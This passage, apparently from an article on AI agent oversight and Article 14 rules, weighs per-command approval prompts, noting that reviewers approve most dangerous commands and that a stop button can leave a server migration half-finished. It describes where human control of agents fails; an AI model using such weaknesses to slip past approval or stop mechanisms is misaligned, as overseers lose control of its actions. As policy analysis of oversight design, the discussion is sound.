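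Anthropic has argued against rules requiring approval of every action because they create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run with few interruptions, but its argument fits the evidence. Prompting for approval of each command is hard to call effective, however strict it looks, if reviewers approve most dangerous commands.

Article 14 also requires that a system halt in a safe state when a person stops it. A button that stops the agent between any two commands isn't enough, because it could leave the applications split between the two servers.
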